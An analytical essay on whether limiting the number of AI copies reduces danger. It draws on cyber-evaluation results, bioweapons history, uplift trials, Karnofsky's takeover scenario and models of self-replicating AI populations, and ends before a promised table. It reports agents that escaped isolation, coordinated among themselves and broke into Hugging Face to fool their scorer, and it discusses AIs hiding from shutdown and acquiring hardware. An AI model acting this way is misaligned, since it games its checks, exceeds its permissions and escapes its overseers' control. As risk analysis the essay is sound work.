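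Extra tokens may let a model finish longer tasks without making it cleverer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for a model to complete it 80 percent of the time. For the leading models, this rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. As a rough guide, AISI says a one-minute task takes a model thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions.

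Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that each task tends to need its own fairly predictable number of tokens. As the token budget grows, longer tasks come within reach one after another, so the average success rate can rise smoothly. A person given two days for a job instead of two hours can likewise get more done with the same ability.

AISI's best-known long task is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first successes. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Anthropic's model completed the task in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Its results were still improving when it reached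 the token limit.

By August, the two best closed models had finished six and seven of their ten attempts, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The open-weight model Kimi K3 finished one of ten and averaged 17 steps. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model in cyber skills, averaged 11. All four had the same limit of 100 million tokens, so the differences came mainly from the models rather than the amount of computing.

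Prices vary even more than results. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On easier tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28. One Opus 4.6 attempt at The Last Ones costs as much as about 70 DeepSeek attempts, but those 70 would help little if they all got stuck in the same place. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular security skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

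The Last Ones is easier than a real attack on a well-defended company. The models begin with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. An attacker who could be discovered at any moment would not have unlimited time or a hundred risk-free attempts.

### When a small owner can catch up

The third premise in the case for monitoring running AIs is that serious danger needs many copies. This premise is weak for any harm that depends on solving a few hard problems whose answers are easy to check, because someone with little computing power can use all of it on those problems. Ord adds that longer thinking makes more models capable of a dangerous task, including models that seem harmless in a short test.

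If one owner has 20 copies and another has 10,000, the second has 500 times as much computing power, or about nine doublings. If each doubling adds the same amount to the chance of success, this is a large advantage at any given moment. But the smaller owner can do the same work by taking longer, since 20 copies do in 500 days what 10,000 copies do in one. Limiting the number of copies slows the work down, which is valuable if defenders use the time to repair whatever the AI might attack, but it offers less protection against an owner with no deadline.

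Modest hardware is a much greater handicap if the AI needs a lot of inference to perform well. Suppose an AI reaches expert standard only with a hundred times the computing per task that a human-level copy would need. In the low case, where one gaming card runs one copy, a job that takes an expert 20 hours would take the card 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks. An owner with a thousand cards could do the same job in two hours if the work divided well. If longer thinking stops improving the AI's work before it reaches expert standard, the owner of one card can't reach that standard by waiting.

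### Why a brain-like AI might differ

These measurements come from language models, which gain a lot from longer thinking partly because their first answers are hasty. A human-level copy would already draft, check and revise as a person does, so ten times more thinking time might improve its work less than it improves a language model's.

Continual learning could have the opposite effect. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, a model's parameters stayed fixed. Once its working text passed 130,000 tokens, it had to replace the older part with a summary. A brain-like AI would learn from the work itself, so a year on one problem could turn it into a specialist. METR's comparisons suggest that people keep benefiting from larger budgets for longer than today's agents do. If a brain-like AI resembled people in this way, the language-model results would underestimate what one copy could achieve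 over a long period.

Ord's exchange rate would also lose much of its meaning for an AI that learns while it works, because training and inference would not be separate uses of computing power. The AI's owner would still have to decide whether to give one copy more experience or run several copies at once.

Several copies of one AI might be less useful than several human scientists, who bring different educations and habits to a problem. The copies start with the same knowledge and may make the same mistakes until they have learned different things from experience. If so, one copy running on a single card for ten years might achieve more than ten copies running for one year, and a limit on the number of copies would not prevent this.

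## What a few copies add to what hired experts can already do

A few AI copies can do a lot of work for a patient owner, but so can a few able employees. For decades, cults, terrorist groups and governments have recruited scientists to make weapons, often with poor results. The marginal danger of some AI copies is the extra harm their owner could do with them, compared with spending the same effort on human experts. If five copies add almost no danger, a government can ignore small owners and watch only the large ones.

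### The argument that a few copies change little

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A human-level copy does intellectual work about as well as a very able person.
2. Anyone who wants such a person's work can hire one.
3. So five copies add no more than five new employees would, and dangerous groups could have hired five people all along.

Someone can accept this and still think experts are dangerous. The claim is only that AI doesn't increase the danger, and that the lack of a catastrophe so far shows how little small teams can do. But that record is much less comforting if dangerous groups have rarely managed to hire good experts, because then nobody has seen what those groups would do with expert help.

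Copies could be far cheaper than people, because one copy working all 168 hours of the week replaces about four employees. At the rental prices Byrnes quoted in 2023, running a copy for a year would cost up to about $3,500 in the low case and $35,000 in the middle case, or less than $10,000 per employee replaced. In the high case, a copy would need more than a thousand data-centre chips and cost about $14 million a year, so hiring people would be much cheaper.

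### Finding people who will do it

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Iran tried to hire scientists from the Soviet biological weapons programme, but most of its offers failed. Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999) reports that the programme's senior scientists had salaries averaging $100 a month, and often didn't receive even that, while Iran offered some of them as much as $5,000 a month. Russian scientists said that at least five colleagues had gone. Tucker attributed the failed offers to Russians' reluctance to leave their families and live in an alien culture. He also warned that some scientists might be helping foreign programmes from home, so the true number of recruits could be higher.

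Some willing experts found no buyer. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of one of the main Soviet institutes, wrote in his memoirs that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992 and to the president of a Russian republic in 1993. He reportedly heard nothing back from either.

Approaching experts also creates witnesses. The public learned of Iran's offers partly because scientists described them to the New York Times. In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain, and by March 1990 the American and British governments were pressing Moscow to close the programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Until then the Soviet government had hidden the programme's full scale for nearly two decades, despite its enormous staff. A police state can evidently keep its recruits quiet for a long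 time, but a cult or a criminal gang has much less power over people who leave.

Terrorist groups attract educated members. In CTC Sentinel (2026), the terrorism writer Peter Bergen recalls a study he co-wrote of 79 people behind five major jihadist attacks. More than half had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees, most often in engineering. This makes it easier for a group to find someone who can follow technical advice, but it doesn't mean the group has a microbiologist.

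An AI copy could also refuse to help. Companies train their models to turn down requests about weapons, but this works unevenly. Bergen cites tests by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, published in July 2026, in which a third of 27 AI models gave what the testers considered real help with planning or making a mass-casualty weapon. Someone who trained a brain-like AI at home could leave out such safeguards. Once one copy cooperated, the owner could duplicate it, whereas each human recruit has to agree separately.

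So the second premise is weak for the groups that worry governments most. A small group that can't approach a specialist without risking arrest would gain much more from a few copies than a rich state with its own universities, which can already find experts.

### One copy compared with one employee

The first premise is also only roughly true. A human specialist takes years to educate, and a group that hires the wrong one has to start looking again. An owner of AI copies could have one study microbiology and another engineering, then duplicate whichever proved useful. A brain-like AI might need months or years to learn a new subject, but only one copy would have to do it.

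However, much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied past weapons programmes, argues that knowledge is a bigger obstacle to biological weapons than materials are. According to a George Mason University summary of her views (2024), even a thorough understanding of civilian biology doesn't easily carry over to weapons, and AI doesn't remove the barrier, because new tools require new expertise. The need for new expertise is less of a problem for a human-level copy, which could work out how to use the tools itself. But an AI that had learned biology from books and videos would never have handled a culture dish, and a person would have to do that for it.

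Working around the clock is also worth less in a laboratory. If a project needs one month of thinking and nine months of experiments, a copy that does the thinking four times as fast as an employee finishes it in about a week, which shortens the project from ten months to a little over nine. The owner still needs premises, equipment, materials and people to use them, all of which cost money and may attract attention.

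### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a private group trying to make weapons of mass destruction. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed former leaders of the cult, several of them in prison, for the study *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011).

Lack of money didn't hold Aum Shinrikyo back. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

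Aum Shinrikyo's chemical programme partly succeeded. In March 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000. For the biological programme, members made hundreds of tonnes of liquid and sprayed it around Tokyo and at American naval bases, apparently without making anyone ill. Bleek thinks the most likely reason is that the cult never had a harmful strain. He adds that the programme would probably have failed anyway, because its methods of growing, processing and spreading the material were all crude.

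At the study's launch, Danzig explained the difference between the two programmes by saying that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but a biologist needs "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) also reports him saying that the cult's lead biologist specialised in viruses, while its main efforts involved bacteria. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please the cult's founder.

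A few AI copies could have helped with some of this by supplying the missing speciality and perhaps persuading the leaders to take the warning signs seriously. For example, the cult sprayed one of its products even though mice had shown no symptoms when it was tested on them. But the leaders might have ignored an AI's warnings too.

Copies would have made the greatest difference to secrecy. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprints the CNAS study's main observations, including that the group's leaders did most of the key work themselves. This made the programmes easier to hide but "significantly limited access to the skill sets available for weapons development". According to the study, other groups are likely to face the same choice between secrecy and expertise. A group with AI copies could avoid part of this choice, because it could add expertise without telling anyone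 else about the plan.

However, the copies couldn't have given the members hands-on skill or protected the buildings from the police. Enforcement was remarkably lax but still badly disrupted the work. In 1990, when police arrested three leaders over a land purchase, the cult feared a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Danzig's team estimated that makers of ordinary bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years, a rule of thumb quoted by Fox News. Good advice from the copies might reduce failed attempts and so leave the police less time to interfere.

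Aum is a single, very strange case, and Bleek warns that later groups may be less inept. But groups with more resources have done little better. Bergen points out that the Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and could tax a population larger than New York City's, yet its chemical weapons remained crude.

The FBI concluded that one real expert, Bruce Ivins, acted alone in sending the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins researched biological weapons for the US government and had the skills, the materials and a secure laboratory, far more than a copy on a gaming card would have. Bergen compares him with the gunman who killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016 without any training from a terrorist group. The comparison shows that expertise doesn't automatically produce mass casualties. It is weaker evidence of how much harm an expert could do, because Ivins posted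 letters to particular people and may not have been trying to kill as many as possible.

### What the Soviet Union used tens of thousands of people for

At the other extreme, the Soviet programme employed about 70,000 people, according to Kenneth Alibek, a former senior manager whom Tucker cites. Some 40,000 of them, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers, worked for Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives a lower total of 25,000 to 32,000.

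The size of the Soviet staff is a poor guide to the smallest team that could do serious harm, even though either figure would make five copies look trivial. The Soviet government wanted to fight a war with these weapons, and much of its workforce was there for that purpose. Leitenberg describes seven or eight standby factories that could together have begun producing thousands of tonnes within a year. The programme also had a large test site and designed weapons for bombers. A group that wanted to start an epidemic wouldn't need most of that.

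The programme's scientific record is more relevant. By 1990 it had tested 13 disease agents together with the means to deliver them. But its stockpile still consisted of unmodified strains, even though it had thousands of scientists, state backing and nearly two decades of work on genetic engineering.

A shortage of knowledge was partly to blame. From the 1930s to 1964, the Soviet leadership backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose followers suppressed modern genetics. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a paper from the US National Defense University, says that most Soviet microbiologists still didn't understand molecular biology in the early 1970s. The government could order more people to work on weapons, but their universities hadn't taught them the subject. A few AI copies with that knowledge might have helped the government more than thousands of extra staff, because they could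 have taught the scientists it already had. Marginal danger can therefore be large even for a state, if the copies know something that its own experts don't.

### Trials of AI help in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest hands-on trial so far of how much present-day AI helps people who have no expertise. Earlier trials had at most ten participants.

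The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes. About half the participants could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the usual safety filters. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks.

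Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells and finished that task about six days sooner, but the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and materials to use. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

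Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. AI might have done anything from lowering the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. People with AI also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, they reached the step more often than the other group did.

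Advice that helps with most steps adds little if it fails at the hardest one. A gain of 1.4 times on each of three tasks would multiply to about 2.7 if the gains were independent, but the same model's estimate for the three central tasks together was only 1.3. The AI group was also slightly less likely to finish assembling the DNA, which was one of the three.

AI helps novices far more when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models roughly quadrupled novices' odds of answering correctly. The table compares the two studies.

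| Measure | With AI and internet | With internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Laboratory: growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Laboratory: growing cells, people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Computer: all biology tests combined | over 17% | about 5% |
| Computer: virology test | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Computer: test on human pathogens | 41.3% | 10.4% |

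AI was a much worse laboratory adviser than its test scores suggested. One of the trial's senior researchers recalls in a post for METR (2026) that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters who had not seen the results expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group to complete the central tasks.

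The trial was too small to settle the matter. So few people succeeded that it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the central tasks. The researchers also provided an equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, which made the work easier than it would be for a real group. The models it used are now more than a year old, and we found no later trial of the same kind with newer ones.

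Even a precise result wouldn't measure marginal danger as defined here, because the comparison group had a search engine and no human expert. A skilled biologist helping in person might have improved the participants' work far more than either the search engine or the AI did. The search engine is the right comparison for a group that can't recruit anybody, but not for a state, which can hire experts. Participants in the AI group also had to consult the models by typing questions or uploading pictures, and 40 percent of them never uploaded a picture. A human-level copy could watch the work through a camera, notice mistakes as they happened and learn from the previous week's failures. Its help would probably be worth more than a factor of 1.4, though people would still have to do the physical lab work.

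In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that the chance of an outbreak caused by people would be twice as high if a future trial found that AI gave novices a fivefold gain. The 2025 models almost certainly fell short of that. The forecast also implies that most of the obstacles would remain even with a fivefold gain, as Aum's experience suggests.

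### Where no laboratory is needed

In computer security, a copy can do the whole job itself. It needs no materials and can tell within seconds whether an attempt has worked. Single agents have already completed The Last Ones, the simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, though the open-weight model Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts.

If each of Kimi K3's attempts cost $85, the highest price AISI gave for other models, a success would cost about $850 on average. An expert would cost $2,000, assuming a rate of $100 an hour. The saving is modest, but someone who buys computing time doesn't have to find a skilled criminal, trust them or share the proceeds.

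The hiring premise is more plausible for hacking than for biology, however. Criminal gangs and intelligence services already employ hackers, and many people have the skills. A few copies would add to the threat these groups already pose, but would give somebody with a grudge and no contacts a new ability. Because nobody defends the simulated network, success there doesn't mean the same model could break into a well-guarded company.

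Unlike laboratory work, a successful cyberattack can spread to many targets. If one copy of an AI finds a flaw in a program that many organisations run, the attacker may be able to exploit it against all of them. The harm then depends on how widely people use the program rather than on how many copies the attacker has. But defenders can use the same kind of AI to look for the flaw first, and a single repair can protect every user who installs it.

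### A copy better than anyone for hire

The discussion so far treats each copy as a good specialist. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes considers more powerful AIs, which can do original science as well as John von Neumann, and says that causing a new and deadly pandemic is "probably achievable by one or a few" of them.

If he is right, the argument from hiring fails at its first premise. Nobody can hire someone as capable as von Neumann for such a purpose, because there are hardly any such people and they prefer other work. The argument also barely applies to an AI that acts against its owner's wishes, which is Byrnes's main concern. Such an AI has no employer who might otherwise have hired people, so everything it does adds to the danger.

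Byrnes presents the claim as his impression and doesn't explain how the AI would get the physical work done. The Soviet record is some evidence against it, since thousands of scientists made slow progress on a related problem. But they used the methods of the 1970s and 1980s, which have improved a great deal since, and many had learned their biology under Lysenko's influence. Bergen reports that in August 2026 Stanford scientists announced 16 new viruses designed by an AI program. None causes disease in people, and he stresses that such work is still very complex and needs special laboratories.

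An AI without hands would have to rely on people, who might not know what they were helping with. Bleek thinks that ordinary members of Aum often worked in its weapons facilities without realising what the facilities were for. That makes Byrnes's claim more believable, but any helper or supplier might become suspicious. A brilliant scientist might find a plan that needs fewer people. No past case shows whether such a plan exists, because no group with that intention has had such a scientist.

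Even if it is unlikely, this possibility matters for efforts to control AI by limiting how much of it people can run, because it would make *n*, the dangerous number of copies, as low as one. In the low case for hardware, the whole operation would run on a gaming PC.

### Outnumbered by the defenders

One reply is that small owners will always face much larger ones. If a gaming PC can run one AI as capable as von Neumann, a company with 100,000 data-centre chips can run hundreds of thousands of them, or a smaller number of far cleverer AIs. On this view, what matters is how the attacker's AI compares with the defenders', and a few hostile copies would be heavily outnumbered or outmatched.

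Byrnes answers that absolute capability matters more. An AI that can cause a pandemic is still dangerous when a cleverer AI exists elsewhere, unless somebody uses the cleverer one to protect people. He doubts that its owners would. They might fail to coordinate, find that attack is easier than defence, or not try. His example is gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He says the world's many clever people and powerful institutions have failed to ban it because most of them aren't working on the problem and a few are making it worse.

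The example is only partly convincing. Gain-of-function research has respectable supporters who believe it helps prevent disease, while an attempt to start a pandemic would have almost none. Governments might act much faster against an obvious threat. But they would have to act before the first attack, when the threat was still a forecast and protection was expensive.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, adds that people may not trust even a well-behaved AI enough to let it defend them. A hospital, for instance, would have to let an AI rewrite the software that runs its equipment. He also mentions limited resources, and doubts that better computer security, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remedies he considers are extreme. They include forcibly preventing anyone from building out-of-control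 AI, and giving friendly AIs the power to defend the world without human control.

A large number of defending copies would be most useful where defence is mainly intellectual work. They might design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and agree to take it. Software is easier to protect. Suppose a widely used program has 1,000 serious flaws, and defenders find and repair 99 percent of them, leaving ten. If an attacker with a few copies has a 5 percent chance of finding each remaining flaw, the chance of finding at least one is about 40 percent. If the defenders use many more copies and repair 99.9 percent, only one flaw remains and the attacker's chance falls to 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how outnumbering the attacker can help a great deal, provided that the defenders run their copies on this task and users install the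 repairs.

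## What would take thousands or millions of copies

Causing a pandemic or carrying out a cyberattack might take only a few copies of an AI. Replacing a large part of the workforce, watching a whole population or overpowering governments would take an enormous amount of simultaneous work, so limiting the number of copies could prevent these. The limit would fail if a few copies, or their owner, could quickly make thousands more.

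### How many copies each outcome needs

The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. A copy that works around the clock replaces slightly more than four of them, so replacing a tenth of the workforce would take about 80 million human-level copies. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI's hardware in October 2025 could do as much work as about 7 million people, counting only tasks that its models could already handle. The estimate ranges from 400,000 to 300 million because nobody knows how much AI text equals a day of human work. Dividing the hardware's computing power by 10^15 FLOP/s per brain gives only about 100,000 workers.

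Surveillance can need millions of copies too. Suppose a government wanted human-level copies to listen to an hour of conversation a day from each of 50 million people. Each copy could cover 24 people, so the job would take about 2 million copies. If a program that needed less computing power picked out the most suspicious 1 percent, about 20,000 copies would be enough. Persuasion takes fewer. Talking to 10 million voters for half an hour each over a month would take about 7,000 copies, though the conversations might not change anyone's mind.

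Speeding up AI research might take even fewer copies. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI labs have around 10,000 staff combined, and about 2,300 copies could do that much work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be able to run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 percent of its computing power.

However, running more copies leaves fewer chips for experiments, as Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out. If an AI's ideas were no better than those of the best human researcher, a lab would do best to run no copies. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a project with over a thousand agent sessions in which agents queued for graphics chips that were only about 13 percent busy. After the team reorganised the queue and made other changes, the agents tested 3.6 times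 as many candidate programs per hour on the same chips. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents beat one on three of four tasks but did no better on the AI research task.

This bottleneck would be weaker for a brain-like AI that learns on a few chips, because its experiments would need little computing power. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate the first impressive brain-like AI from superintelligence. If he is right, the 80 copies left over from a three-month training run could do that research in at most about a month, so reaching superintelligence wouldn't take large numbers of copies. He contrasts this with the AI 2027 scenario, in which crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years. Each million would take 80 copies nearly 3,000 years.

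### What larger groups achieve

Ten times as many copies rarely produce ten times the result. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave groups of AI agents six hours to rebuild pandoc, a document converter, without internet access. A single agent's version passed 34 percent of the tests, compared with 51 percent for 128 agents and 55 percent for 1,024. Larger groups did get results sooner. The group of 128 passed 30 percent of the tests within half an hour, while a single agent hadn't done so after two hours.

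How the owner organises the copies also matters. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, compared ways of organising 100 agents on problems with an automatic scorer. On all four tasks where they tried both, the best answer from ten separate teams of ten beat the answer from one team of 100, by 8 to 30 percent. Enlarging a single team from 64 to 100 agents lowered its average score on all four tasks. Members of a large team tend to settle on the same approach, so splitting them into separate teams produces more varied attempts.

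The largest published effort is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. The work took about 130 billion tokens, and the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Eighty copies writing ten tokens per second each would need about five years to produce that much text. But nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in around 50 hours, and OpenAI hasn't shown that the harder problem needed 10,000.

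### Karnofsky's argument that AI could defeat humanity

The best-known argument from numbers is in Holden Karnofsky's 2022 post on Cold Takes. He asks whether AIs would win if they attacked people, leaving aside why they might. He argues that they could, even if no single AI were smarter than a very able person.

He expects the first owner to be able to run several hundred million copies, more than 1,000 times the staff of Google and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. In his scenario, these copies would earn money, rent more hardware and research ways to run AI more cheaply, which could increase their number to billions. People could try to switch off the servers, so the AIs would need sites that were safe from shutdown. They might persuade or threaten people into renting property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing normal work.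 From these sites, they could develop weapons or take control of other people's equipment.

| Step | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Matching a large part of the human workforce | Number of copies |
| Earning money and adding hardware | Speed of growth, more than the starting number |
| Securing a site that nobody shuts down | Secrecy and human helpers |
| Developing weapons and equipment before people respond | Number, speed and ability |
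| Getting AIs around the world to act together | Coordination |

Much of the argument depends on the AIs coordinating, which Karnofsky assumes at the outset. One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single group of AIs could overpower the rest. He replies that this would not help if the AIs sided with each other against people. That is true, but AIs with different owners and training might have no reason to take the same side. Copies of one AI are more likely to share goals, so a limit on numbers would be most useful against them.

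The argument's first step no longer holds when training is cheap, because the owner of a brain-like AI trained on modest hardware would start with a few dozen to a few hundred copies, far too few to rival an army. The later steps could still follow if the number of copies grew. Karnofsky thinks a world with few AIs might be more dangerous, because an AI that tried to copy itself would have little competition for server space.

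### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a large scale without permission. OpenAI was testing their computer security skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages for the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research.

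OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in the attack. Many had tasks that they couldn't complete by the permitted method. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

Having many agents helped in several ways. Individual agents made the key discoveries, but hundreds of others could use a discovery as soon as it appeared on the shared message board. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients delegated parts of their work to others. Other agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but gave the group useful information. A lone agent would have had to stop after such a failure. Wijk and colleagues concluded that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't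 have reached some of the group's milestones alone.

The case doesn't show how many agents the break-in required, because nobody has repeated it with fewer agents. Some of the 700 duplicated each other's work. The case also doesn't show that only 700 out of tens of thousands were willing to attack, since most agents never found the message board. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on it during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. The investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the records and expect that some errors remain.

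The agents had recruited each other, but they were still running on OpenAI's hardware and within its time limits. By the morning of 12 July, many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators had identified, and the attack on Hugging Face slowed markedly. Agents with their own hardware would not have faced OpenAI's time limits.

### How a few copies could become many

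An AI or its owner can add copies by buying hardware, renting it or taking over other people's. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes a loop that researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed in 2023, in which copies earn money to pay for more copies.

A simple example shows how fast the loop could run. It rests on five assumptions.

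1. One gaming card runs one copy, as in the low case.
2. A card costs $2,000.
3. Each copy works around the clock and earns $10 an hour after electricity and other costs.
4. The owner spends all the earnings on new cards, which arrive immediately.
5. No copies are lost, and neither wages nor card prices change.

Each copy then pays for another in 200 hours, so the number of copies doubles about every eight days. Ten doublings turn one copy into 1,024 in about 12 weeks. An owner who starts with 80 copies reaches 1,000 in a month. Only the hardware per copy varies in the table.

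| Case | Cards per copy | Cost of a copy | Time to double | Time from one copy to about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | $2,000 | 8 days | 12 weeks |
| Middle | 10 | $20,000 | 12 weeks | 2.3 years |
| High | 4,200 | $8.4 million | 96 years | 960 years |

Growing by buying more computing power is therefore a serious possibility in the low case, slow in the middle case and practically impossible in the high case, unless copies earn far more than $10 an hour.

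Renting is faster because the owner doesn't have to save up for a card. In the low case, at the 2023 price of 40 cents an hour and with customers paying weekly, one copy could become more than 17,000 in three weeks if it didn't run short of work or chips first.

**Competition** would reduce earnings. A thousand copies netting $10 an hour would make $88 million a year, which a large economy could easily absorb. A million would make $88 billion, about twice Anthropic's reported annualised revenue as of May 2026 (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). To sell that much work, the copies would have to cut their prices or find new kinds of customer, while companies with large data centres offered the same services. If net earnings fell to $1 an hour, doubling would take 12 weeks even in the low case.

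**Identity checks** make it harder for an AI to act without a human owner, but they do little to stop a human owner, who can show a genuine passport. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models with RepliBench, a set of tasks that an AI would need to master to spread by itself. The tasks include opening a cloud account, passing a simple identity check and running a working copy on another machine. The models weren't yet a credible threat, but they succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving rapidly.

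**Chip supply and prices** would limit anyone buying or renting computing power. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of using a graphics chip rose by about 30 percent in 2026. Its *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a given language model grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand, by rough measures, grows about tenfold. A new population of AIs would have to outbid other customers, but rising prices wouldn't stop an AI that stole its computing power.

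### When losses outrun growth

The worked example ignores shutdowns. If the authorities, or the companies whose machines the copies used, shut down half the copies in every 200-hour round before those copies could pay for replacements, the population would stop growing. If they shut down a tenth each round, the population would reach 1,000 copies in 14 weeks instead of 12.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply the same idea to AIs that spread by breaking into computers. In their model, the population changes at a rate proportional to

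*N* × (*κ* × *p* − *μ*)

where *N* is the number of AIs, *p* is the chance that an attempt to get more hardware succeeds, *κ* is the number of new AIs per existing one after a success, and *μ* is the fraction lost during an attempt. If each AI works alone, *p* doesn't depend on *N*, so the population grows or shrinks whatever its size. If they work together, *p* can rise with *N*. A small group may then die out while a larger group of the same AIs grows.

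In one example, 16 AIs succeed 10 percent of the time but need to succeed 20 percent of the time to make up for their losses. With a weak benefit from cooperation, the population starts to grow only above about 463 AIs. This threshold is very sensitive to the assumptions. Doubling the parameter for the benefit of cooperation lowers it to about 86, and halving the parameter raises it to over 13,000.

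Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't say whether any existing population is near its threshold. They assume that hardware stays plentiful and that a large population is no easier to discover than a small one. Wang and colleagues' results also give reason to doubt that a bigger group always does better, although a population could avoid the problem by splitting into teams. If such a threshold exists, a limit on numbers could be very effective, because a population below the threshold would shrink by itself. But the limit would not protect against AIs that could each replace their own losses.

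Byrnes explains growth in terms of "free energy", meaning opportunities that nobody has used yet. These include profitable business ideas, badly secured chips, chips for rent whose price nobody has bid up, and people whom an AI could manipulate. A brilliant AI may find plenty of these opportunities where people and weaker AIs see none. The first AI to take some chips can also use them to get more.

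Byrnes attributes to Paul Christiano the hope that well-behaved AIs will take these opportunities first, leaving little for a dangerous one. Byrnes doubts they could do this in time, because he expects brain-like AI to go from nearly useless to superhuman in at most two years. The hope is more realistic if progress is slower, because security teams with AI tools would have time to repair weak systems and competing businesses would already have taken much of the easy money.

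### How much hardware there is

Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. The five leading users it identifies probably had less than half. The table takes each company's figure from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and converts it into a number of copies that each learn separately, assuming 80 gigabytes of memory per H100-equivalent.

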